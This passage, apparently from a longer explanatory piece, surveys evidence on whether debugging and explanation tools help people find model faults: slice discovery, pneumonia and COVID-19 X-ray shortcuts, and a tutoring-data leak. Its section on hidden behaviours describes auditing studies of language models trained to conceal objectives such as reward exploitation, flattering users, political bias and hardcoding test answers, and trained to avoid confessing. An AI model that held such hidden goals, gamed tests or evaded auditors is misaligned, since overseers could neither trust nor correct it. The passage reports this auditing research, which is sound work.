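Slice discovery algorithms direct the user straight to the errors, so they might be more helpful. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students and a model that detected objects in everyday photographs. The students saw groups of 20 photographs chosen by Domino, by a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, or at random from the model's errors. For each group, they described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

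Johnson and colleagues checked the descriptions on a separately collected sample of matching images. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
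| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. That is still one of the better results for any of these tools, because the users had no hint about what to look for.

Students were no more likely to describe a slice correctly when it was coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two algorithms' slices overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out errors within a group even when the model does no worse on the group as a whole. For example, a model that misses 30% of stop signs in any weather will miss about 60 of 200 photographed in snow. An algorithm could present 20 of those errors as a slice, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the snow caused them.

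The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three of them looked at each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices.

More recent slice research often measures something other than what people would conclude from the slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, scores its slices by how well they match groups of errors the researchers already know about. *GH-ESD* (2025) acknowledges that the search can miss faults that are rare in the evaluation data, and calls for closer cooperation between algorithms and people.

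### Hidden behaviours in language models

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden fault and ask others to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a fourth team that could only talk to the model did not. The result therefore does not separate the value of interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, from that of reading the training data.

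A trial with four teams is also too small to compare many tools, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained copies of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two methods of instilling each behaviour with two methods of discouraging the model from confessing, which produced 56 models.

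1. The agent questions a model, using ordinary chat and one additional tool.
2. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
3. Another language model judges whether any of the guesses is right.
4. The researchers repeat this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
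| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools therefore needed no access to the model's internals. They simply collected many varied samples of what the model would write.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average. The autoencoder tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the most active directions. In one set of runs, the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder tool, which listed directions related to AI governance. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that used a helper model.

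In another case, the model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder listed directions for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a relevant clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Something similar happened to the data scientist who saw the spike at 38.

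The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing, tools that use internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. A more capable agent might make better use of the evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current tools of this kind have produced no clear gains for auditing agents.

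*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a different approach, which briefly trains a small number of the model's parameters on a fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor does not know what triggers it. The method worked in controlled settings, but the paper leaves a comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

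### Chest X-rays

The best-known successes outside the laboratory come from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images and 1% of the NIH images showed pneumonia, so a model could do well just by recognising the hospital. The AUC here measures how well the model ranks images with pneumonia above those without.

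| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University, not used in training | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The model did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai. The high AUC for the combined images was misleading because much of it came from telling the hospitals apart. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would have shown this without any explanation method.

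Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both sites. They also built training sets that differed only in the rate of pneumonia at each hospital. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, results improved on new images from the same two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. They used heatmaps to illustrate which parts of an image revealed the hospital, such as the labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

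In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) relied more on explanations. They studied networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays, and concluded that the networks used confounding factors instead of signs of the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they first tested the networks on new datasets, where their performance dropped. They then used heatmaps, some of which highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. To investigate these cues, they also generated altered X-rays and edited images by hand.

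The explanations showed what the shortcuts were, but the drop in performance had already revealed a problem. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data is not enough, since a shortcut may also work in another hospital. Explanations have a clearer advantage when that happens, as they did with the horse photographs.

If researchers can guess the shortcut, they can look for it directly in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single image property, such as sharpness. If one of these networks can separate COVID-19 cases from the others, that property is a potential shortcut. The method found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

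### A fault in a tutoring model

Importance scores played a larger role in a recent case. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) studies models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. In one dataset, duplicate rows leaked the answer into a feature that recorded the student's recent accuracy. That feature ranked first of 13 features in importance, with a score of 1.384. After the researchers rebuilt the data, it fell to fifth, with a score of 0.213.

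A difficulty measure also included the answer for its own row. It accounted for about 36% of the total importance and lowered the AUC on held-out data from about 0.77 to 0.63. Tests that removed features exposed both errors, and the researchers withdrew a conclusion based on the faulty data. They do not claim that only their importance method could have worked.

### Why published successes give no success rate

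Ten published successes could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000. Researchers who look for a fault and find nothing rarely publish that result, and an audit that misses a fault looks the same as an audit of a sound model. Published cases also tend to leave out the false alarms that somebody investigated and dismissed.

Experiments with planted faults do provide a rate, but only for the faults the researchers chose to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that the results of auditing games can vary with how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether these results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sparse autoencoders would look better on a benchmark with more faults like scepticism towards AI regulation than on one with more faults like faking test results.

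### What separates the successes from the failures

The cases suggest three conditions under which a summary is more likely to help, though no experiment has varied all three together.

Users do better when they already suspect a fault. DeGrave and colleagues had seen performance drop before they looked at a heatmap, and Zech and colleagues set out to test whether models would work in other hospitals. In Adebayo's experiment, a warning lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 for people who saw concept scores. But the warning made no difference for those who saw heatmaps or influence rankings, so suspicion alone is not enough.

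Faults are also easier to find when they correspond to a named feature in the summary. If a column called "recent accuracy" is at the top of a ranking, an analyst has something specific to check. A blurred background has no such column, and a heatmap can only highlight the affected pixels. Some models make their predictions from named concepts to avoid this problem. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes sessions in which computer science students marked such concepts as spurious.

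Finally, somebody has to test the suspicion by changing something or collecting new data. About 39% of the descriptions that students wrote from the algorithms' slices were wrong, and only testing them on new images showed which ones. For the horse photographs, the test was to erase the source tag. For the dip at 38, the lender could mark the invented ages as missing, retrain the model and see whether the dip disappears.
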